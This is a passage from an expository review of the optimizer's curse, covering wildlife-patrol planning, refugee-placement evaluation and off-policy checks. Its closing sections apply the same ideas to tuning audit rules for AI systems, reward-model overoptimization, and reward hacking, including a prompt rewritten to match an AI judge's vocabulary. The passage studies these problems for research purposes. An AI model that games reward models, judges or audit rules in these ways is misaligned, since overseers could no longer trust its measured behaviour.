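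The negative coefficient could also arise because rangers remove the snares they find, leaving fewer to find the next month even if poachers have not changed their behavior. Rangers may also patrol more around a cell where they expect trouble, which could make the neighbor coefficient positive. The data are consistent with deterrence and displacement, but a controlled change in patrols would provide stronger evidence.

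Their planner, MIRROR, alternates between searching for a good patrol policy against the poacher models considered so far and searching for a poacher model under which the current policy has large regret. It then computes how to randomize among the policies it has collected. In the table of four schedules, for instance, choosing at random between B and C would reduce the largest regret from 3 to 2 if poachers responded to each schedule as before.

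In simulations with 25 to 100 cells, MIRROR had a lower maximum regret than every alternative, including a worst-case planner and one that assumed the middle value of every uncertain parameter. MIRROR was built to minimize maximum regret, so this is partly a test of whether its search works. Xu and colleagues computed maximum regret in the same simulator, over the policies and poacher models that the algorithms had already generated, so the true value could be larger.

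The simulated poachers also responded to patrols with a default coefficient of −5, although the largest estimate from the park was −0.31. Different scales of patrol effort may explain the gap, but the simulated deterrence may also have been stronger than the measured deterrence.

### Subtracting a penalty

An uncertainty penalty is easier to compute, because it does not require the planner to solve a game against nature. It also improves on the earlier limit on regret, which was twice the largest error at any commitment. Suppose that the prediction Vᵢ for every commitment is within βsᵢ of its true value μᵢ, where sᵢ is the model's stated uncertainty. Let k be the commitment with the highest penalized value, and b the best commitment. Then

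μₖ ≥ Vₖ − βsₖ ≥ V_b − βs_b ≥ μ_b − 2βs_b

The regret is at most 2βs_b, which depends only on the uncertainty about the best commitment. Large errors elsewhere do not weaken this bound as long as the model's estimated uncertainty is also large there. The realized value is also at least as high as the penalized prediction.

The guarantee is weak if nobody has tried the best commitment, because its uncertainty is then large and the planner will probably avoid it. Like shrinkage, the method also fails if the model's error estimates are too low.

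### Poaching records in PAWS

The later version of PAWS uses such a penalty. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes how PAWS predicts poaching and plans patrols, using data from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth national parks in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Rangers record where they walked and what they found.

The records are biased because rangers choose where to patrol. Some areas have years of data and others almost none. Detections are also rare, with up to 200 negative records for every positive one.

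A detection proves that poachers were in a cell, but rangers also miss snares, so they can find nothing in a cell where poachers have been. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers remove only about 10% of snares. Suppose that poachers attack each of two cells in half of all months. If rangers detect 80% of the attacks in the cell they patrol heavily and 20% in the other, they will record poaching in 40% of months in the first cell and 10% in the second. A model trained directly on these records would predict four times as much risk in the heavily patrolled cell, and a planner using its predictions would send even more patrols there.

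To reduce this bias, PAWS trains several classifiers for different levels of patrol effort and combines their predictions. The classifiers for higher levels leave out negative records from cells that rangers barely searched but keep all the detections. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a survey by researchers who worked on PAWS, reports that this approach predicted more accurately. But the available test data are also ranger detections, so greater accuracy means that the model better predicts what rangers find, which may differ from what poachers do.

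### Uncertainty from Gaussian processes

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* uses Gaussian processes to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A Gaussian process predicts the risk in a cell from the records of similar cells, where similarity depends on features such as terrain and distance from the park boundary. The uncertainty is small when there are many records from similar cells, and stays close to its initial level when a cell is unlike any that rangers have visited.

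The simplest version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose the uncertainty about a cell's risk has an initial variance of 1, and the model has one observation from another cell, with a noise variance of 0.25. If the similarity between the cells is r, the remaining variance is

1 − r² / (1 + 0.25)

The variance falls to 0.35 with a similarity of 0.9, but only to 0.99 with a similarity of 0.1. PAWS predicts a yes-or-no outcome, which requires a more complicated calculation, but the principle is the same.

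This kind of uncertainty reflects a lack of data, so it helps counter the optimizer's tendency to pick poorly known areas. But predictions can fail for other reasons. If rangers consistently miss snares hidden in dense forest, many visits will lower the model's uncertainty while it wrongly predicts that the forest is safe. The uncertainty estimate also does not account for poachers who move after the patrols change.

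### What the PAWS planner maximizes

For each cell v, the model predicts the probability gᵥ(c) that rangers will detect poaching if they spend effort c there. It also gives an uncertainty score νᵥ(c), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Among the routes that rangers can complete from their post, the planner looks for the one that maximizes the sum over all cells of

gᵥ(cᵥ) − β · gᵥ(cᵥ) · νᵥ(cᵥ)

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. For example, one cell might have a predicted detection probability of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.8, and another might have a probability of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Without a penalty, the first cell is worth more. With β = 1, the first is worth 0.06 and the second 0.20.

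Because the penalty is proportional to the prediction, it lowers high predictions more than low ones with the same uncertainty. This makes it a suitable correction for the optimizer's curse, which mostly affects high predictions. The penalty also keeps rangers away from places they know little about, so a park that used it every month could end up with very good data on only a small area. It would be sensible to reserve some patrols for exploration and not judge them by how many snares they find.

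The objective counts expected detections, so the patrol that scores highest might not protect the most wildlife. If a patrol deterred every poacher from a cell, it would find nothing there and receive no credit. Counting detections is still reasonable for planning the next month, since snares are easier to count than prevented attacks.

### How PAWS arrived at a 30% gain

The PAWS study says that accounting for uncertainty increased the detection of snares by an average of 30%. This figure comes from the model, not from counts of snares. Let C_β be the patrol that the planner chooses with penalty β, and C₀ the patrol it chooses without one. The study compared them by the ratio

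U_β(C_β) / U_β(C₀)

where U_β is the penalized objective. The planner chose C_β because it maximizes U_β, so the ratio cannot be below one unless the search fails to find the best route. The comparison would have shown an improvement, or at worst no change, even if the uncertainty scores had been random numbers.

The four schedules from the start of this section show how misleading this can be. The planner that averages over the models chooses B without a penalty and C with a penalty of one standard deviation. B's penalized value is 4.09 and C's is 5.20, so the same ratio gives a gain of 27%. But C saves 6.4 animals on average and B saves 6.8, so the expected result is 6% lower. C saves 22% fewer animals than B if M1 is correct, and more than twice as many if M2 is correct.

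The same holds for PAWS. The ordinary patrol, C₀, maximizes the unpenalized prediction, so the model's own best estimate is that the cautious patrol would find no more snares than C₀. The case for caution is that the optimizer's curse probably inflates the estimate for C₀. That may well be true, but only patrols or independent data could show whether correcting for it is worth 30%, less, or nothing.

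A park could get some evidence from its own records by withholding the latest season from training and checking whether cells with high but very uncertain predictions yielded fewer snares than expected. The records cover only cells that rangers visited, so most of the least certain predictions would remain untested.

### Field tests of the risk map

The PAWS group has also sent rangers to check its predictions. In the earliest test that Perrault and colleagues describe in the survey, rangers visited two areas of Queen Elizabeth that they had rarely patrolled but that the model considered likely hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than were found in 91% of earlier months. Ford and Kar, who report what appears to be the same test, mention a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers had not yet set.

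A longer test in the park lasted eight months and covered 27 areas that the model had classified as high or low risk. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. This is much better evidence than a single good month, because it compares areas over the same period and allows for differences in patrol effort. The model had also made its predictions without using data from these snares.

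*Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports further tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok. Rangers patrolled areas from different risk groups, and the study compared their detections, adjusting for patrol effort. It concludes that the model's ability to separate risky areas from safe ones carried over to both parks. The relevant evidence is the difference between the risk groups. The results also include 38 cells with attacks and more than 1,000 snares removed. Removing the snares is a practical achievement, but their number alone is weak evidence about the model, since rangers in Murchison Falls already remove more than 1,000 in an ordinary year.

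These tests all checked the ranking of areas by risk. They did not compare the planner's routes with those rangers would have chosen, or routes planned with and without the penalty. The tests in Murchison Falls used a model based on decision trees instead of Gaussian processes. The tests in Srepok used Gaussian processes, but again to choose areas by predicted risk.

A good ranking makes an optimized route more likely to do well but does not guarantee it. The planner combines many cells into one route, and the predictions for those cells may be wrong in the same direction. The route's success also depends on how detections change with patrol effort, which a comparison of high-risk and low-risk areas does not test. Poachers may also move once rangers patrol a hotspot regularly. If the displacement that Xu and colleagues found is real, a patrol could detect a lot of poaching in its first month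 while poaching increases in a neighboring cell.

### Trials of the schedules themselves

A park could test the whole system by randomly assigning patrol posts or months to either optimized routes or the rangers' usual ones. The park would also need to count snares found in neighboring areas and run the trial long enough for poachers to respond. Adding a group with routes optimized without the uncertainty penalty would show whether the penalty helps.

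Researchers ran a similar comparison on the Los Angeles rail system in 2013, with fare evaders as the followers. The first game-based schedules had failed because late trains and emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers then planned for such interruptions and tested the new schedules against the usual ones over 21 days. According to the survey by Perrault and colleagues, officers on the new schedules caught significantly more evaders. The trial is direct field evidence for an optimized patrol, but it provides little evidence about learned models of the follower because the main change was in how the planner handled interruptions.

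PROTECT, the US Coast Guard's system for scheduling port patrols, models attackers' behavior using QR. After deploying it, with no additional resources, the Coast Guard found that its patrols were less predictable and reported more illicit activity in the port. The increase is encouraging if it means that patrols detected more, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the offenses counted are not the terrorist attacks that PROTECT was designed to prevent.

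By 2020, the PAWS group was integrating its system into SMART, the software that more than 800 protected areas use to record patrols. That would give researchers enough parks for a randomized comparison of routes. Neither of the two more recent robust planners has yet been tested in such a comparison. Xu and colleagues evaluated MIRROR in a simulator, and the diffusion-based planner's results come from synthetic data and past records.

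## Audits: how much of a reported gain is real

The 30% gain reported for PAWS came from the same model that had chosen the patrols. Researchers who optimize decisions with data often measure their gains this way. Bastani and Bastani, with Bryce McLaughlin, surveyed *Management Science* papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision against it, and reported how much the decision would improve results. A keyword search returned 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111 from the titles and abstracts, and the researchers kept 55 after reading the full texts. All but two relied on model-based evaluation, in which a fitted model predicts the results of decisions that nobody has yet made.

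Of the remaining 53 papers, 35 used the same fitted model to choose the decision and to evaluate it. The other 18 evaluated the decision with new estimates of a model from the same family. Nine papers gave confidence intervals for the gain, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey covers a single journal and only papers that advertised a gain, so it does not show how common the practice is elsewhere. The researchers did not test the decisions against real outcomes, so the survey also does not show that any particular gain was false.

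### Four defenses

Many of the papers gave no reason for trusting the model's figure. The rest usually offered one or more of these:

- The model predicts new data accurately, changes little when refitted to another sample, and is well calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.
- The historical data come from random assignment, so hidden differences between people do not distort the model.
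- The family of models is rich enough to include the truth.
- One part of the data chooses the policy, and another part trains a separate model to evaluate it.

Accuracy was the most common defense, used in 25 papers, followed by stability in 19. Together, the four defenses seem to rule out the optimizer's curse. The expected disappointment is zero if the evaluating model is right on average for every decision and its errors are unrelated to the choice.

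Evaluating a policy on a separate sample does not guarantee an accurate estimate of its value, because a model that is accurate on past decisions may be inaccurate on the new ones that an optimized policy makes. Let R(x, t) be the evaluating model's average error, predicted minus true value, for people with characteristics x who receive treatment t. The policy's predicted value then exceeds its true value by the average of R(x, t) over the treatments it selects. That average can be large even if R is close to zero for almost every combination of person and treatment in the data.

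### A good fit with the wrong formula

Bastani and Bastani give an example in which a straight line fits a curve closely and still leads to the worst possible choice. Think of t as the dose of a drug, between 0 and 1. Suppose the benefit rises in a straight line to 10 at a dose of 0.98, then falls steeply to 0 at a dose of 1. Researchers give random doses to an unlimited number of patients and fit a line through the origin. If the peak has height M and occurs at dose t₀, the fitted slope is

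M(1 + t₀)/2

which is 9.9 here. The line is within 0.3 of the truth at every dose up to 0.98, and it explains 92% of the variation in benefit. But it slopes upward everywhere, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1, predicts a benefit of 9.9 and gets 0. A dose of 0.98 would have given 10.

Random assignment does not prevent this mistake. Sample splitting doesn't prevent it either, because a second group of patients would produce the same line. Moving the peak closer to 1 makes the line more accurate overall but does not reduce the false gain.

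The example is deliberately extreme. Bastani and Bastani count the line as well calibrated because it is so accurate overall, but for the 2% of patients with the highest predictions, it predicts a benefit of about 9.8 when the average is 5. Researchers could catch such errors by checking predictions near the decision they plan to recommend. This is much harder when the model has dozens of features, because few past cases may resemble the recommended one.

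### A penalty that creates false differences

Flexible models such as random forests can avoid assuming the wrong formula, but they need regularization, which keeps a model simple unless the data strongly support a more complicated one. Bastani and Bastani show that regularization can produce a false gain even when the model family includes the true model.

In their example, an agency places refugees in city A or city B. Each refugee has a score x, which averages zero, and the outcome is bx plus noise in either city, so placement makes no difference. The analyst fits

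outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

where t is 1 for city B and 0 for city A. The correct weights are 0, b and 0. But almost all past refugees went to B, where x and tx are the same number. The data therefore determine the sum β₂ + β₃ very precisely, but not how to divide it between the two weights.

The analyst uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Putting the whole weight on x gives a sum of b², while dividing it equally gives 2(b/2)² = b²/2, so the fitted weights are each near b/2. The model then predicts bx in city B but only bx/2 in city A. With b = 10, a refugee with x = −1 has a predicted outcome of −10 in B and −5 in A, and the optimizer sends everyone with a negative score to A. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the predicted average gain over sending everyone to B is b/(2√(2π)), or about 2.0, but the true gain is zero.

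This model passes all four defenses. It predicts accurately because hardly anyone went to A, and it is stable because the penalty divides the weight the same way in every sample. A second model trained on new data would show the same false gain.

If a fixed share of refugees went to A and the penalty faded as the data grew, the error would eventually disappear. The proof avoids this by making placements in A rarer as the sample grows. This is somewhat realistic, because a larger agency may also have more cities and more kinds of refugees, and therefore many combinations it has rarely tried.

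A form of shrinkage causes the false gain here, even though shrinkage is recommended in the earlier theory section as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. Its effect depends on the direction in which the estimates shrink. The ridge penalty pulls predictions for city A toward zero, which makes A look better for refugees with poor prospects. A penalty on β₃ alone would have pulled the model toward the assumption that the cities are equally good, which is true here.

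### A simulation with nothing to gain

American resettlement agencies choose where many newly arrived refugees will live. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and six co-authors proposed in *Science* that agencies predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then choose the placements with the highest total predicted employment. Model-based evaluations in that study and a later one estimated employment gains of 22% to 75%.

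Bastani and Bastani simulated a version of this problem in which no placement policy can do better than random assignment. They gave the simulated refugees characteristics that matched the published statistics and placed them in 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Suppose two refugees have personal effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and two cities with one place each have effects of 0.5 and 0.1. If the stronger candidate goes to the better city, the chances are 0.55 and 0.15. If they swap, both chances are 0.35, so the expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way.

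In each run, the researchers trained a model on 33,000 refugees and used it to place another 1,000. They repeated the placement step 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, the model-based evaluation gave a false gain of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains in this version of the simulation but larger ones in other versions.

The later placement study had also checked its results with models trained on resampled versions of its data. In the simulation, this check reduced the false gain from the boosted trees but left it large. It did not help with a regularized logistic regression, because every resampled model made nearly the same mistake.

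A large model-based gain is therefore weak evidence that a placement policy works. Bastani and Bastani stress that the simulation does not show that the real policies fail, because some refugees may really do better in particular cities. They argue that the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. The roughly 30,000 records here are enough to train a model that looks accurate and stable, but spread over 43 locations, they are too few to check its estimates precisely without relying on a model.

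### Counting the cases that match

The usual check that doesn't need a model is inverse propensity weighting. It uses only past cases in which the old assignment matched the one the new policy would make, and weights each case by 1 divided by the probability of that assignment.

Suppose an agency placed 50 farmers and 50 teachers at random, sending each person to city A with probability 0.8 and to city B with probability 0.2:

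| | Placed in A | Found work in A | Placed in B | Found work in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Teachers | 40 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

In total, 39 of the 100 found work. The proposed policy sends all farmers to A and all teachers to B. Its matching cases are the 40 farmers in A, with a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 each, and the 10 teachers in B, with a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 each. The estimated number of jobs is

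20 × 1.25 + 4 × 5 = 45

so the estimated gain is six percentage points, if city B has room for all the teachers. No model of employment enters the calculation.

The estimate is unbiased but noisy. If one more teacher in B had found work, the estimate would have risen from 45 to 50. In a location that received only 1% of past refugees, each matching case would have a weight of 100. The method requires that every proposed assignment had some chance of occurring in the past, that the weights use the right probabilities, and that one person's placement does not affect another's outcome.

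Augmented inverse propensity weighting reduces the noise by starting from a model's predictions and correcting them with the matching cases. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of farmers will find work in A and 60% of teachers in B, or 55 people in total. The farmers in A did as predicted, but only four of the ten teachers in B found work, instead of the predicted six. With a weight of 5, that shortfall of two becomes ten, and subtracting it from 55 again gives 45. The two methods agree here because the example is simple. In general, a good model makes the augmented estimate more precise, and even a bad model does not bias it if the assignment probabilities are known.

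### The matching researchers' reply

Bastani and Bastani sent their criticism to the researchers behind both placement studies before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by applying both kinds of weighting to real records from a large American resettlement agency. They reused the 2018 study's data, predictions and placements, and also tried newer models on all of the agency's unrestricted placements from 2016. They had found through interviews and statistical checks that the agency's past placements were close to random.

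The estimated gains are in percentage points, relative to actual employment rates of about 34%. These results use the historical placement frequencies as probabilities, with 95% intervals in parentheses. "Pooled" means the researchers treated all the small locations as one to avoid very large weights.

| Data and placement method | Model alone | Weighting alone | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
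| 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 study, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer models, everyone placed at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| The same, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| Newer models, placed on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| The same, pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |

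Bansak and colleagues also report four versions that use estimated placement probabilities. Across all ten versions, weighting alone gave a higher gain than the model in six and a lower one in four. All ten gains from weighting were positive. If the original gain had been as illusory as the one in the simulation, they should have been around zero and sometimes negative.

This is evidence for the matching policy, but it leaves the size of the gain very uncertain. The interval for the 2018 study runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the model's figure, and the intervals for weighting alone include zero in four of the ten versions. The versions also reuse many of the same refugees, so they are not ten separate tests. The estimates are consistent with Bansak and colleagues' conclusion that the optimizer's curse did not drive the original results, but they are too imprecise to rule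 out a substantial overestimate.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models did not overestimate the gain because regularization made them understate the differences between locations. That may be right for this agency's data, but boosted trees also produced the false 60% gain in the simulation, so using this type of model does not generally prevent overestimates.

Neither kind of weighting would detect competition among the refugees. Past placements had scattered the welders, but if the policy sent most of them to one city, they might compete for the same jobs. An average gain can also hide losses for particular groups of arrivals. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2025) argues that for some pools of refugees, existing matching methods may lead to less employment than the earlier placement policy would have. Answering these questions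 would require a trial of the new placements.

### Choosing a policy whose gain can be demonstrated

The policy with the highest predicted value often agrees with few of the past assignments, which makes its gain hard to verify. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* proposes taking this into account when choosing the policy. If τ is a policy's expected gain and s is the standard error of its weighted estimate, the evidence for the gain depends on

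z = τ / s

and a value above about 2 counts as statistically significant. For each level of expected gain, the method finds the policy with the smallest s. The decision-maker then chooses between larger gains and more demonstrable ones.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy with the highest z achieves only half the largest possible expected gain. Two patients each received a treatment or nothing on the toss of a fair coin. Treatment raises each patient's average outcome from −1 to 1, but the standard deviation of outcomes is 1 for the first patient and only 0.1 for the second. Treating both gives the largest expected gain, with a z of 2.0. The policy with the highest z, about 10, always treats the second patient but leaves the first almost entirely to the coin. Its z is higher because keeping the first patient's chances nearly unchanged removes most of that patient's noise from the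 comparison.

The method's main test used a randomized experiment in which a pharmacy chain sent 22 different text messages to encourage flu vaccination. After dropping incomplete records, the researchers trained their models on about 475,000 patients and kept about 203,000 for testing. Choosing the message with the highest predicted effect for each patient was predicted to raise the vaccination rate by 20%, but the weighted estimate was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The inference-aware method found a policy with a similar estimated gain that was significant at the 95% level, and another with half the gain, significant at the 99% level.

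The researchers label these two policies by the significance tests they passed. If they picked the policies after seeing the test results, the tests overstate the evidence, because when many policies are searched, some will pass by luck. The paper recommends choosing one policy before the test. The fall from 20% to 3.5% does not depend on how they picked these policies, and it is the clearest case here of an optimized policy doing far worse on real outcomes than predicted.

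In a separate refugee simulation, the model predicted large gains even when placement had no effect, but no policy from the inference-aware method passed the significance test. When placement had a small effect, the inference-aware method found policies that passed, while the policy with the highest predicted gain did not. The method therefore makes a real gain easier to confirm, but its predictions of that gain are still too high.

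### When the check can be trusted

Weighting protects against the optimizer's curse only if the policy was chosen without using the test outcomes. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, examined what happens when researchers break this rule. The policies in this benchmark rank people by how much they are likely to benefit and treat a fixed share at the top, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Li fitted each policy to the same data that evaluated it and used an augmented weighted estimate:

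| Data | Error in the policy's estimated value |
|---|---|
| Fully simulated | +23.6% |
| Infant health records with simulated outcomes | +6.9% |
| Hillstrom, a marketing experiment | 0.0% |
| Jobs, a small job-training experiment | −0.2% |
| Lenta, a marketing experiment | −3.8% |

The estimates were too optimistic on the first two data sets but not on the three from real experiments. Li attributes the difference to how easily the models could overfit. Outcomes were continuous in the first two data sets and yes or no in the real experiments. But Li knew the true value exactly only in the simulated cases and had to compare the estimates for the real experiments with another noisy estimate. The Jobs data also had only 132 to 203 usable records. The results show that reusing data does not always cause a noticeable overestimate, but they do not show that reuse is safe with real data.

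Cross-fitting, a common remedy, made the optimism worse. It trains the outcome model on one part of the data and applies it to another, but in this test the policy was still chosen using all the data. Such a policy favors treatment for people who happened to do well with it. Their luck partly raises the predictions of a model trained on their own outcomes, but a model trained on other people predicts less than they achieved, and the weighted correction adds the luck back. Over the two optimistic data sets and six further simulations, cross-fitting increased the error by 16% to 36%. Choosing the policy without the test outcomes as well reduced the error by 58% to 92%. The result then describes the average performance of policies the procedure would choose, which may differ from the value of one particular policy.

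In Li's tests with the least random assignments, plain weighting was off by more than 10% in about 8% of cases when the old policy used the same scores as the new one, but in 32% when the old policy was unrelated. Replacing the true assignment probabilities with estimates had an even larger effect, raising the failure rate from 6% to between 37% and 63% in the broader set of tests. The augmented estimate was almost unaffected, because the outcome model compensated for errors in the weights. Li notes that the simulated assignment rules were unusually hard to estimate, so failures may be less common with simpler rules. The result still matters to park services, which often have to reconstruct past coverage probabilities from patrol records.

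### Why reweighting fails for commitments

The weighted estimate can be badly wrong for attackers because their choices depend on the defender's probabilities, whereas a refugee's job prospects in a city do not depend on how likely the agency was to send people there.

In the three-building example from the first section, the guard's position is random each day with known probabilities, so the records look like a perfect randomized experiment. Suppose the coverage has always been (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the attackers follow SUQR, so that 3.5% of attacks fall on A, 21.8% on B and 74.7% on C. The defender considers posting the guard at C permanently. Giving a weight of 10 to the 10% of days when the guard was at C, it estimates an average loss of 1.22 per attack, compared with 4.78 at present. No other coverage has a lower weighted loss, so an optimizer would choose this one.

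Once attackers saw that A and B were never guarded, about 75% would attack A and the rest B. The defender would lose 8.51 per attack, seven times the estimate. The records include every position of the guard but only one coverage, and the attackers responded to the coverage. Weighting the days therefore estimates the loss if the guard moved and no attacker noticed.

To use the method properly, the defender would have to assign whole coverages at random, and few defenders have records of doing so. A coverage that nobody has used had no chance of appearing in the data, so the defender cannot calculate a weight for it. The augmented estimate has the same problem, because without matching cases it is just the model's prediction.

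Commitments are easier to study when the leader can make different ones to different followers. An employer could offer randomly chosen workers different bonus schemes, and a tax authority could announce different audit rates to different firms. The leader could then reweight the results, as long as each follower responded only to its own commitment. Workers who compared their bonuses, or firms that moved income to a branch with a lower audit rate, would break this condition.

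Patrols are harder to separate in this way because poachers can move between neighboring areas. A park service would need to assign coverages at random to distant areas or different seasons. If the poachers in an area learn from one another, a season there may provide little more information than a single observation, however many snares the rangers find.

A trial of the new coverage avoids these problems with old data, but it needs many attacks. In the three-building example, changing the coverage from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) reduces the true loss by 0.69 per attack. The defender would need about 230 attacks under each coverage to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that attackers act independently. A large park might record that many in a year, but an airport could not. If the park tried several coverages and kept the one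 with the best results, it would need another season with that coverage to learn how well it works.

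## Rules tuned against predicted AI behavior

The overseer of an AI system can be a leader, as a park service is. It fixes an audit rate, a penalty for violations or a reward scheme, and the AI system then acts under that rule. *Audit Games* (2013) models a human version, in which a hospital commits to a plan for auditing access to health records and to a level of punishment, and an employee then decides which records to misuse. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies that allow for the equilibrium least favorable to the leader, which is more cautious than the usual assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. It leaves open how to audit when checks are noisy or partial, as they usually are with AI systems.

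These models calculate the follower's response from known payoffs. An overseer doesn't know an AI system's payoffs, or whether the system has any, so the overseer would have to predict the response from tests or simulated agents and could then choose the rule with the best predicted outcome. Unlike a park service, an overseer can run the same follower thousands of times under each candidate rule. That provides far more data, but it also makes it easy to compare a great many rules.

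### A hundred equally good rules

Suppose an overseer writes 100 candidate rules and tests each on 200 independent runs. Unknown to the overseer, the system violates every rule in 5% of runs. A typical rule therefore shows about ten violations, with a standard deviation of three. If F(k) is the chance that a single rule shows k violations or fewer, the expected number for the best-looking rule is

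Σₖ (1 − F(k))¹⁰⁰, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

This comes to 3.2 violations, or 1.6%.

| Violations under the best-looking rule | Observed rate | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 1% or less | 21% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 39% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% |
| 5 or more | 2.5% or more | 7% |

The overseer would expect about a third of the violations that will occur. An ordinary confidence interval does little to reveal this error. For three violations in 200 runs, the usual 95% interval is 0.3% to 4.3%, which excludes the true rate. The winning rule has three or fewer violations about 60% of the time.

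Retesting the winner on new runs corrects the figure. With 200 new runs, the result will average 5% and usually fall between 2% and 8%. With 2,000, it will usually fall between 4% and 6%.

The spread of the 100 observed rates also gives the overseer a prior, which a park service with only one patrol schedule lacks. Chance alone would give these rates a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the actual spread is no wider, the overseer has no evidence that the rules differ, and shrinkage would move every estimate to about 5%.

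The fresh test does not correct a bad choice. If one of the 100 rules had a true rate of 3%, the overseer would pick it only about 13% of the time. The rest of the time, the fresh test would show that the chosen rule's rate is about 5%, but not that one of the 99 discarded rules was better. The fresh test also uses the same version of the system in the same test environment, so if the system behaves differently in real use, both tests will have the same error.

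No one seems to have published a study that tuned an oversight rule on a learned model of an AI system's behavior and then measured how far the result fell short of the prediction. The closest evidence comes from studies with only some of these features.

### When the learned model stands for the judge

Researchers have measured this kind of search most closely in the training of language models. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts the answer that people would prefer. They then optimize a language model's answers for a high predicted score. The reward model predicts a judge's preferences rather than a follower's response to a rule, so these studies are evidence about the optimizer's curse in general more than about tuned oversight.

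In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, whose judgments would have been expensive to collect. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimized answers against these smaller models, and checked the gold score during optimization. They optimized either by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

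They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new answers and the original ones. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The gold score followed these two curves:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, a developer who quadruples the best amount of divergence loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the gold scores with up to 60,000.

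Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the decline. If the predicted score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of predicted score brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true score. This is the same factor as in Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula. It means that the optimizer gets less than predicted, but more optimization still helps. Since the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or some other mechanism is at work. A penalty on the KL divergence gave no better gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

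More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the task as choosing among options with normally distributed values, as Smith and Winkler did, but the optimizer sees only M noisy comparisons between pairs. If σ is the standard deviation of the values, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of options that suit a particular prompt, the expected gain over an uninformed choice is at most

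σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Beyond a certain point, a larger K adds nothing unless M also grows. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the judge, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy choices, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

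Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A developer without a gold judge would have to guess where to stop and would usually end up with a lower gold score. In both studies, the "true" scores came from a model much larger than the ones being optimized against. It could therefore expose their errors, but people might have judged the answers differently.

Newer examples show the same gap with other kinds of scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal reasoning with a score that rewards surface features such as citations and legal jargon. During training, this score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The researchers had designed the score to reward those features, so the result shows the effect of optimizing a bad measure, but not how bad a learned measure would be. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large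 Models* (2026) finds over-optimization in several training methods, and also when developers only select among finished answers.

Revising a written instruction can raise a system's scores without improving its work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a system that looks for defects and has an AI judge check its explanations. A revised prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. This is a single example from Wahi's own earlier work, but an oversight rule may also be a short text that someone revises until the scores improve.

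### Rules tuned on simulated people

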